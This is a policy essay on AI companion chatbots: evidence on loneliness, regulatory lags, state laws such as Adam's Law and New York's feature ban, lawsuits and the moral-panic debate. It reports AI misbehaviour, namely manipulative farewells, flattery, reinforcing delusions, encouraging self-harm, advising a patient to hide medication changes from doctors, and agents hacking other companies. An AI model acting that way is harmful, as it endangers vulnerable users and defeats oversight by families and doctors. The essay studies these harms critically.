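Companions can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reviews experiments in which talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a stranger. People felt less lonely largely because they felt heard, and the effect also appeared in a week-long study. De Freitas, who led these experiments, also led the work on manipulative farewells, which shows that the same kind of product can pressure people when they try to end a conversation.

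In another study, students who texted a fellow student every day became less lonely than those who texted a chatbot. The comparison slightly favored the human partners, because the students had briefly met them first. Still, a chatbot is probably the worse choice for someone who has friends to text.

The strongest evidence of benefit is for chatbots designed for mental health. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly after using a therapy chatbot, compared with people on a waiting list. In another study, college students who used a wellness companion for six weeks had better well-being than those who did not. It is easy to do better than a waiting list, and a chatbot designed for therapy may be much safer than a romantic character. But many people can't afford a therapist or would wait months for one,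 so the comparison with a waiting list is often realistic.

Some users credit a companion with saving their lives. Maples and colleagues (2024) studied 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These accounts are no stronger as evidence than those of users who blame a chatbot for their delusions, but they deserve equal consideration. A rule that cut off all emotional conversation with chatbots could also do harm, which coroners' records would not show.

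### Children, rare harms and the data companies hold

The average effects on adults appear small over a few weeks and depend on what people would have done instead. They may not hold for a 13-year-old, who may become attached or bored more easily. Researchers can't reasonably assign children to use an affectionate chatbot for a year, but they could pay families to go without one, as Zhao and colleagues paid adults.

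Trials can't settle the question of rare harms either. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial of 1,000 people would include, on average, fewer than one such user that week. Testing whether a design makes such crises more common would require hundreds of thousands of users, and only the companies can study that many.

Like social media platforms, the companies that make AI companions and assistants already log use and run experiments. They know the probable ages of their heaviest users, and how use changed when a new model became warmer or gained memory. In 2026, OpenAI tested a feature that helps ChatGPT detect risks that build up over many messages, and reported that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without it.

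The GPT-4o update was a natural experiment because OpenAI released it to users over two days and withdrew it a few days later, for reasons unrelated to individual users' mental health. OpenAI could count how often signs of delusion, suicidal intent or attachment appeared in conversations before, during and after the update. Its long account of the episode includes no such count. The company has good reason to keep the conversations private, but it could publish the totals without revealing anything about individual users.

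## How quickly governments have responded to AI companions and assistants

New York became the first US state to regulate companion chatbots on 5 November 2025, just under three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Governments responded more slowly to social media. Instagram was about 15 years old when Australia and Britain brought in their main rules to protect children on social media. But three-quarters of US states still had no companion chatbot law in September 2026, and the laws then in force required little more than notices and crisis referrals.

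### The three lags

Replika, an app that gives each user an AI friend, opened to the public in November 2017. Character.AI followed in September 2022 and ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

Italy acted first, in February 2023, when its privacy regulator ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data because the app could harm children and emotionally vulnerable people and did not check anyone's age. The regulator relied on the EU's general privacy law, so it didn't have to wait for a new law. But the order applied only to Luka, and other companion apps stayed available. At about the same time, Luka stopped Replika's characters from taking part in erotic role-play, and many adult users wrote that they had lost a partner. Luka restored the feature for existing customers within two months.

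The table gives the first rule in each place that applied to more than one company.

| Place | First general rule | In force | Since Replika | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Notices and crisis protocols | November 2025 | 8 years | 2 years 11 months |
| California | The same, with extra duties for minors | January 2026 | 8 years 2 months | 3 years 1 month |
| Australia | Enforceable industry code | March 2026 | 8 years 4 months | 3 years 3 months |
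| EU | Duty to tell users that a chatbot is AI | August 2026 | 8 years 9 months | 3 years 8 months |
| Britain | None aimed at companions | | 9+ years | 4+ years |
| 38 other US states | None by September 2026 | | 8 years 10 months + | 3 years 9 months + |

Every lag is five years longer if counted from Replika's release instead of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's release is probably the fairer starting point for a general rule, because far fewer people confided in chatbots before 2022. New York's lag is three years and two months if counted from Character.AI's release.

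The evidence lag is also short. New York's law came into force two years and nine months after the first official warning, if the Italian order counts as that warning. The first large trial of chatbot use, by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came out in March 2025, less than two months before New York's legislators voted. It found very small average effects and is very unlikely to have been the reason for the law.

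As with loot boxes, looking only at finished cases is misleading. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the states with companion laws. By 1 September, New York, California and Hawaii had laws in force, and nine other states had passed laws that start in 2027. The median launch lag for the first three is about three years, but the median for all 50 states is still unknown because more than half have no law. The three states have about 18% of the American population, and all twelve have about 30%.

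Other counts suggest more state activity. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) cites 464 bills in 49 states since 2025, including bills about AI in health care, and more than half of those states have enacted at least one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts only chatbot bills, about 126 of them in 37 states in 2026.

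The effective lag is unknown, because nobody has measured whether people's exposure to the harmful features fell after a law took effect.

### Deaths and private lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, saying that the chatbot had encouraged him. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI later settled with the family, so no jury decided what caused his death.

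Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him for months and helped him plan it. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue the conversation. Cynthia Montoya of Colorado also blames a chatbot for the death of her 13-year-old daughter, Juliana Peralta.

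The lawsuits now extend beyond teenagers and self-harm. In March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the usual legal claims as defective design, failure to warn of known risks, negligence, and deceptive marketing.

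These claims resemble the ones that succeeded against Meta and Google in Los Angeles. The families have an advantage over those plaintiffs because Section 230 covers what users post, whereas a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. But they have the same difficulty proving causation, because many of the people who died were already in distress.

The deaths seem to have led to laws much faster than Molly Russell's did. New York's law took effect just over a year after Garcia sued, whereas Britain's child-safety duties started more than six years after Ian Russell told his daughter's story. New York's measure also had an easier route, because Governor Kathy Hochul put it in the state budget, which the legislature had to pass anyway and did in May 2025, according to the public broadcaster WSKG (2025).

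### Notices and crisis protocols

New York's 2025 law covers an AI system only if it remembers past conversations to keep the user engaged, asks emotional questions without being prompted, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that never asks how the user is feeling could fall outside the law, however much people confide in it. California's SB 243 is broader and covers systems that give human-like responses, can sustain a relationship, and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", whatever their makers intended.

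Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) compares what they require:

| | New York, from 5 November 2025 | California, from 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | To everyone, at the start and every three hours | Where needed; every three hours for known minors |
| Response to suicidal thoughts | Detect them and refer the user to a crisis service | Prevent harmful content, refer the user, publish the protocol |
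| Extra duties for minors | None | Break reminders and limits on sexual content |
| Who can enforce it | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation |

Few people are likely to see the three-hourly notices. According to OpenAI's figures, teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, so a typical teenager would never see a reminder. Heavy users would, but most of them already know they are talking to software.

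The crisis protocols deal with a more serious problem, but they reduce users' privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) points out that a company has to monitor conversations to detect suicidal thoughts, and may end up storing sensitive guesses about users' mental health. California requires "evidence-based methods" of detection without saying which methods qualify.

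California's legislators removed an independent audit requirement from SB 243 before passing it. On the day he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. He feared that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban". His fear was reasonable, because almost any language model can produce a harmful reply if someone tries hard enough to get one. Connecticut has since passed a law with a similar test. According to Tobey and colleagues, it forbids a company from offering minors a companion that the company could reasonably foresee "is capable of" certain harmful interactions.

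### Adam's Law

Newsom signed Adam's Law, a much stricter law named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026, less than a year after the veto. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion, so it probably covers some general assistants.

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that companies must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. If they admit children, they must:

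- assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot
- publish a child safety policy
- turn off long-term memory and push notifications by default
- respond to an imminent threat of suicide by telling a linked parent or giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

The law also requires parental controls and independent audits, and Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it sets time limits for minors. Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but Eichen and Leong read the law as letting companies offer the crisis line instead, which matters for children whose parents contribute to their distress.

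The age check is weak when someone opens a chatbot through an app, because the company can rely on an age signal from the phone. The phone asks for the user's age when the account is set up, so a child who gave a false age or uses a parent's phone would pass. The standard is higher in a web browser, and the attorney general's proposed rules reject self-declared ages altogether. Children may use whichever route is easier.

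A company that excludes minors avoids nearly all the law's other duties. Small companies may find that cheaper than paying for audits. If they do, the law would come close to the ban that Newsom wanted to avoid, at least for all but the largest products.

### New York's ban on twelve features

Hochul signed New York's second law on 28 October 2026, in the last days of her re-election campaign. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, only 65 days later. Where California tells companies to assess and audit their products, New York lists twelve kinds of behaviour that a companion may not show to anyone under 18. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, and Fox Rothschild, a law firm, describe some of them:

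- suggesting that it is human or has feelings
- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the child
- giving replies framed as its own opinions or as emotional appeals
- flattering the child
- encouraging secrecy or self-harm.

This is the first American law to directly target the features that researchers have tested, such as flattery and simulated affection. If those features are the harm, New York's launch lag, measured from ChatGPT's release, is four years and one month rather than two years and eleven months.

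Companies must check ages by several methods and then delete the age data. At least one method must work without a government identity document. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The attorney general can also ask a court to shut a chatbot down.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told both reporters that several categories are broadly worded or undefined. She said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a 15-year-old asks a chatbot which of her two essays is better, the reply "I think the second one is stronger, and the opening is excellent" could count as both an opinion and flattery, though it may be honest and useful. The state's Business Council went further in May, saying the bill would "effectively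 ban minors" from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Whether it would do so depends on how the attorney general interprets the law, and her office probably wouldn't sue over a compliment on an essay.

Vague wording may cause more trouble in court. A ban on opinions and flattery seems to regulate what a chatbot says, so judges could well apply strict scrutiny. Much of Adam's Law concerns memory, notifications and testing, which a state can more easily defend as regulation of product design. However, a company can't easily comply with New York's law by writing a policy document, while it might be able to satisfy some of California's duties that way.

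Both states also acted on a product that few children yet own. California imposed a four-year moratorium on toys with built-in chatbots, according to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site. New York's legislators passed a five-year one, as MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reported in June. New York wants a task force to study how the toys affect children's development during the moratorium. Both states acted without waiting for evidence of those effects. If the moratoriums prove unnecessary, they will have done fairly little harm, because children have many other toys.

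### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

In June 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Most states sued Meta 13 years after Instagram's launch. Florida's lawsuit alleges, among other things, that a gunman asked ChatGPT for advice before killing two people at Florida State University in 2025.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the suits rely mainly on consumer protection law, as New Mexico's did against Meta. The states therefore have to show that OpenAI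 misled the public about safety, which may be easier than proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, as is Florida's. The group that sued Meta in 2023 was much larger and bipartisan. But New York, a Democratic state, leads a 42-state investigation of OpenAI, so the lawsuits may become less partisan. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have both sued and passed chatbot laws, so party doesn't separate the states that sue from those that legislate. Their new laws don't start until 2027, so they had to sue under older ones.

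OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's replies are protected speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that it has since added safeguards. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That timing would help OpenAI. The states also complain about AI agents that hacked into other companies, and ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models. Those demands have little to do with companionship and could slow the cases. Meta's settlement with the states shows what such lawsuits can win, but it took almost three years.

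### What companies changed for teenagers

Companies have often moved faster than legislators, usually after a lawsuit or a scandal. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after the Raines sued. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* suggested at the time that companies were tightening their rules partly to avoid federal regulation.

Character.AI made the largest change. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, though no American law required this. If the ban worked, children lost the product's main feature three years and two months after launch, so the effective lag for them was about as long as New York's launch lag. But the ban depends on identifying children, and in Australia a third or more of the children who kept social media accounts had given an age of 16 or over.

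OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers has stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversation. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that some of these protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers. The group isn't neutral, since it also helped write New York's second law, but that is no reason to doubt a test that others can repeat.

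These voluntary changes support the idea that society can correct a harm without waiting for a new law. But they also depended on the threat of a new law or a large damages award. Companies can reverse them at any time, and smaller rivals can attract the teenagers that Character.AI turned away.

### Lobbying over the wording

Technology companies have mostly tried to shape the state laws rather than stop them. OpenAI supported Adam's Law. Google has helped write chatbot bills, and *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies are seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products.

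Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills introduced in early 2026 in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled an Oregon law but were weaker in similar places:

- Five exempted chatbots that are part of another service, which could have excluded popular products from Meta and Google.
- They limited victims' ability to sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the attorney general.
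- They applied the rules for children only when a company knew fairly certainly that the user was a minor.

Google publicly supported three of the bills. It didn't answer questions about whether it had written the exemptions. Similar wording suggests that it may have, but doesn't prove it. Some safety advocates saw the wording about minors as a loophole. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to it for a different reason, arguing that Hawaii's version, for example, could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data on people's behavior.

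Some bereaved parents opposed these bills as too weak. In *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, a campaigner who writes as slowtechrevolution describes testifying against Colorado's bill beside Cynthia Montoya and calls the bill "worse than doing nothing". They argued that legislators would feel they had solved the problem and move on. British ministers' long wait after the loot box code gives this argument some support, but New York and California both passed strict laws soon after mild ones. The critics seem to have won at least one point in Colorado, where the law that passed requires companies to estimate users' ages. Five of the six states, all but Arizona, now have companion laws.

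The advocates have since copied the method. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* gives legislators ready-made wording for a law that would treat chatbots as products and make their makers liable for defects. More than 70 organisations have endorsed it.

Other critics think the states are doing too much. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that many bills copy age checks and bans that were ineffective for social media, and that differing state laws will burden companies without protecting children. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and narrow safeguards against documented harms. Australia's early results support the criticism of age checks. The criticism of bans applies less to New York's law, which lets children use chatbots but restricts how the chatbots behave.

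### Congress and the attempts to override state laws

Congress has considered several chatbot bills and passed none.

- The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026.
- The CHATBOT Act, from the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz, would require "family accounts" through which parents control children's use, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).
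- The child-safety package that the House passed in June would stop chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals.

A Senate committee then advanced its own proposals, including some on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The two chambers had already disagreed about social media for years, and their dispute now includes chatbots.

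Federal politicians have put at least as much effort into limiting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Donald Trump signed an order against state AI regulation, though it told officials not to propose overriding laws on child safety. States kept regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington's chatbot law, told Tulfo and Liu she worried that a federal law could weaken what the states had done.

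The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects interest in regulation, but any bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible, though differing state laws will continue. Protecting children from chatbots is one of the likelier subjects for a deal, because the White House's March 2026 framework endorsed limits on sexual content and on material that encourages self-harm. A deal might require overriding stricter state laws, in which case a federal law could leave children in New York with less protection than before.

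### Britain, the EU, Australia and China

Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that users make and share, but it leaves out many private conversations with an assistant. In June 2026 the government promised to bar under-18s from romantic companions. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots*, notes that ministers already had the power to act quickly, because a law passed that year obliges them to restrict under-16s' use of online services in some form. But the regulations laid before Parliament in December define a platform as somewhere users see each other's content, so one-to-one chatbots will need separate rules. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport expects the social media changes to start in spring 2027 (*Fact sheet*, 2026). If the chatbot rules start then too, they will arrive about four and a half years after ChatGPT's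 launch.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the draft required chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Since February 2025 the act has also banned AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses such as age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban could cover a companion that pressures a lonely user to stay, but regulators would have to show that the harm was significant, and the average effects in trials so far have been small.

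Australia addressed AI companions through a code that industry groups drafted and the online safety regulator registered in September 2025. Since March 2026, companion services that can produce sexual or self-harm material have had to check users' ages before showing it to them. Unlike the British loot box code, the Australian code is binding, with fines of up to A$49.5 million.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI in December 2025, and the final version took effect in July 2026. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human to take over when a user talked of suicide, and a guardian's consent before a child could use an emotional companion. The launch lag in China is 12 years if counted from Microsoft's companion XiaoIce, which launched there in 2014, or about three years if counted from the apps that followed ChatGPT.

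### Protection for adults and the lack of evaluations

Adults have much less protection than children, although nearly all the trials of harm studied adults. In the twelve American states, adults are entitled to learn that a chatbot is AI and to get a referral if they mention suicide. Some of these states also forbid chatbots to pose as therapists, and Washington will forbid them to claim to anyone that they are human. No American companion law stops a chatbot from flattering an adult, claiming to love them or pleading with them to stay. New York will protect users under 18 from all three starting in January.

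One reason for the difference is that an adult may want an affectionate companion and know exactly what it is. Another is that judges would be more suspicious of a limit on what adults can hear. Adults can still sue after being harmed, and the states' lawsuits against OpenAI cover them too. But a lawsuit helps only people who can show serious harm, not the larger number who might become slightly lonelier.

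No published evaluation shows that any chatbot law has reduced use, dependence or self-harm. This is understandable because the laws are so recent. New York's first one is barely a year old. From July 2027, companies will have to tell California how often they referred users to crisis services. Those figures will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting distress. Because state rules take effect on different dates during 2027, researchers should be able to run a better test by comparing teenagers in states where the rules have begun with those in states where they haven't, provided companies share their usage data.

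## Whether the same process can be relied on for AI products

Governments began to regulate chatbots after about three years, compared with about 15 for social media. But chatbots have also spread much faster, and a fast-growing product can do as much harm in four years as a slow-growing one does in 15. Whether people can rely on society's usual process to correct chatbots therefore depends on how early the rules come and how well they work.

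### What officials learned from social media

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to a dozen technology companies. Internal documents had just shown that Meta allowed its AI assistants to flirt with children. In the letter, published by their national association (NAAG, 2025), the attorneys general admitted that social media had harmed children partly because "government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough", and added, "Lesson learned." In *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States*, Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, said that AI could threaten children in ways "more immediate, more personal, and more dangerous than any prior technology".

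The case for relying on the ordinary process rests on these officials, who promised to protect children with powers they already had. By the end of October 2026, 14 months after that promise, at least seven of the 44 had sued OpenAI. So had Kansas, Montana and Texas, whose attorneys general had not signed. The Texas lawsuit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and asks for restrictions on ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026). Seven out of 44 is a modest start, but most states took 13 years to sue Meta over Instagram.

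Experience with Meta made the new lawsuits easier to prepare. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out that the eight states that sued on 14 October share the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. Many of the claims repeat those that Meta settled in August. Legislators could also build on earlier work. According to *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (2026), companion chatbots went from a "low-risk" use of AI to a target of new regulation within six months.

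Lawsuits can lead companies to act before a verdict. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that lawsuits over AI companions face serious legal obstacles but have already had practical effects. OpenAI, for example, announced parental controls about a week after Adam Raine's parents sued.

However, liability makes companies careful mainly about harms that a jury could blame on them. Some of these involve adults. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the parents of Bowen Wan, an epilepsy patient who died. They allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day schedule for coming off her medication and advised her to keep this secret from her doctors. A case like this gives OpenAI a strong reason to improve its medical advice. But people don't generally sue because they became slightly lonelier or a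 bit too sure they were right in a quarrel. Lawsuits could therefore make chatbots much safer in a crisis without making them any less flattering the rest of the time.

### Why chatbots may be harder to correct

In *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, the law professor Gaia Bernstein argues that governments have little time to act before companies settle on a business model and children come to depend on the product. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, but he recommended decisions that were easy to reverse, while she wants governments to act before they know the full effects. She accepts that early rules may deprive people of benefits nobody has discovered yet.

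Regulators may already be running out of time to act. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) cites surveys in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots and 52% of Americans talked to one every week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users within three years of its release, whereas Facebook took more than seven years to reach 800 million monthly users.

Bernstein overstates her case when she also argues that no company can make its companion safer on its own, because users would leave for a more engaging rival. OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for teenagers before any American law required it. But both companies were under public or legal pressure. Competition probably does work as she describes when a feature is pleasant and its harm is hard to see.

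Chatbots are also harder to inspect than betting terminals, because their replies depend on what the user has said, sometimes over months. Bernstein adds that children talk to chatbots in private, so parents are less likely to notice a problem than on social media, where other people are involved. The conversations do leave a written record that helps explain a disaster afterward, but it does little to prevent one unless someone reads it in time.

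Researchers also have trouble keeping up. In a 2025 article in *Science*, the psychologist Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology's effects on the public, describe a cycle in which companies underfund safety research and independent scientists lack the data to do it quickly. The companies can then cite the lack of evidence when they oppose regulation. Matias told the University of Cambridge that products change daily or weekly and adapt to individuals, so a study "can be out of date by the time it is completed". This matters less if researchers study a feature rather than a particular model. Flattery, for example, has persisted through many changes of model, so a good experiment on it should remain useful for years.

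General assistants may be the hardest products to regulate. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) presents evidence that people who at first preferred human emotional support changed their preferences after routine use of AI. It argues that regulation should clearly cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as companion apps. People rely on these assistants for work, so a government can't take them off the market as easily as it could a betting machine. Dependence may also build up so gradually that even the person affected can't say when it began.

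Legislators can restrict some of an assistant's behavior without banning it, though, because a company can change how its chatbot responds to a lonely user without changing how it edits a spreadsheet. People who use an assistant for work also have reasons to dislike flattery, since they lose money when it approves a bad plan. Demand for useful answers might therefore lead companies to fix some problems that the maker of a companion app would have no reason to fix.

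Existing laws may still fit AI companions badly. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) points out that companions can affect mental health without counting as medical devices, and can create dependence as social media does without falling under the same rules. A regulator that wants to reinterpret an old law, as Japan did with complete gacha, would have to find one that covers the harmful feature.

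### The moral-panic objection

People have worried about new media for centuries, and many of the old fears now seem absurd. In 1941, for example, the American pediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking (Orben, 2020, *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*).

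Even the claim that the latest product is uniquely hard to control was made before, about radio. The number of radios in the United States grew from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. In 1935 the director of a child-study association warned that "no locks will keep this intruder out". People who say that chatbots spread too fast and enter children's private lives are making much the same complaint.

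Age may explain part of this pattern. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a new technology makes people less likely to believe it corrupts the young. Legislators grew up without chatbots, so they may overestimate the danger. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* cites earlier privacy panics, including one over portable cameras, that faded as people got used to the technology.

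But people can get used to a real harm, as drivers did over decades of leaded petrol. A radio drama was the same for every listener, whereas a chatbot can learn what keeps a particular child talking. Preston's mistake is a good reason to distrust the word "addiction" when the only evidence is that children like something, but a much weaker reason to distrust randomized trials of flattery or simulated affection.

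A panic doesn't always lead to a rule. FIRE, an American free-speech group, recalls the 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*, after which the federal regulator received hundreds of complaints. Neither the broadcaster nor Orson Welles, who made the programme, faced formal consequences. The government showed restraint in this case, although FIRE presents the episode as a warning against regulating AI.

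Supporting the claim that governments overreact therefore requires a count of unnecessary rules, not of foolish fears. Hansen and Tickner found only four false alarms among 88 alleged cases, but they looked only at health and the environment, and they required "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. A rule against a risk that scientists thought 60% likely to be imaginary would not have counted as a false alarm. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they had used "questionable criteria" to classify many very uncertain risks as real. This criticism makes their low count hard to rely on, but it doesn't show that overreaction is common.

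There is better evidence that officials receive poor summaries of the research. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared reports on social media and teenagers from three American bodies, all published within 18 months. The reports cited 617 different academic articles between them, with an overlap of less than 1%. The Surgeon General recommended further limits on children's access, while the National Academies warned against going beyond the data, so a legislator could find an authoritative report to support either approach.

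Summaries of research can also make a product seem safer than it is. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, observe that reviewers tend to trust randomized trials most, and that many call concerns about social media overstated because these trials often find small or no effects. Short trials that average over everyone can easily miss slow or rare harms, and trials of chatbots probably would too.

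Orben's two papers can be reconciled because she doesn't use the history of panics to argue for inaction. In her account, politicians respond to public fear by asking scientists for answers, and the scientists start from scratch with each new technology. Their results come too late to guide policy, and then the next panic begins. A moral panic can therefore delay useful rules as well as produce bad ones.

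### The costs of hasty rules

People can lose AI companions they value when a government regulates these products, as has already happened in China. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) studies how users protested together when their companions vanished during the country's move to national rules. It cites a Chinese news report that three popular services, Doubao, Qianwen and Yuanbao, were withdrawing their AI characters as the rules approached. It may be cheaper for a company to remove a feature than to comply, even if the rule would have allowed a safer version.

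*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, warns that blanket restrictions could take away therapeutic benefits. Its evidence comes from people who chose to join the community, so it probably underrepresents those who had a bad experience and left. But it does show that some adults would lose more than entertainment if these products were restricted.

Regulation can also reduce privacy. RealClearWire's *Senate's Rush to Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026) objects that the GUARD Act, the Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors, would make Americans create accounts and prove their age. Adults could then no longer ask anonymously about an illness or a violent partner. Ambrose adds that the CHATBOT Act, which is meant to give parents more control, would have companies collect logs of children's conversations. Those logs could endanger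 a teenager whose parents are the problem. Repealing an age-check law would not recover identity documents that had already leaked.

Ambrose is less convincing about flattery. She argues that people prefer flattering chatbots, so removing the flattery would take away the reason many people use them. But some participants in the British trial of warm chatbots grew more attached while enjoying the conversations less, so wanting to keep talking to a chatbot is weak evidence of benefit. She is right that "sycophancy" is hard to define in a law, because users may disagree about whether a reply is flattery or ordinary politeness.

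She nevertheless accepts that deaths and other serious incidents have shown a need for regulation. She supports crisis protocols for children and proposes replacing age checks for everyone with an optional "child flag" that parents would set once on a device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag. Adults would keep their anonymity, but the flag would not protect children whose parents never set it. Ambrose and Bernstein therefore disagree mostly about which rules to adopt and who should bear the harm when those rules fail.

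### An illustrative calculation of harm

Suppose a product harms each user by the same amount every year. The total harm is then roughly

harm per user × users in each year before the rule, added up
+ harm per user × users in each year after the rule × the share of harm that remains

These numbers are invented for illustration. A slow product gains 2 million users a year and reaches 30 million in its fifteenth year, after which a rule takes effect. A fast product gains 25 million users a year and reaches 100 million in its fourth year, when its rule takes effect. Each user loses the equivalent of $10 a year.

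Before the rule, the slow product does harm for

2 + 4 + 6 + … + 30 = 240 million user-years, or $2.4 billion

and the fast one for

25 + 50 + 75 + 100 = 250 million user-years, or $2.5 billion.

The fast product does slightly more harm, although its government acted 11 years sooner. The difference grows once the rule is in force, unless the rule works perfectly. The table covers ten more years for each product, with the number of users held constant.

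| Share of harm the rule removes | Slow product, 15-year lag | Fast product, 4-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 80% | $3.0 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 50% | $3.9 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 20% | $4.8 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 5% | $5.3 billion | $12.0 billion |

The last row is close to Australia's early results, in which children's use of restricted platforms fell by about a twentieth.

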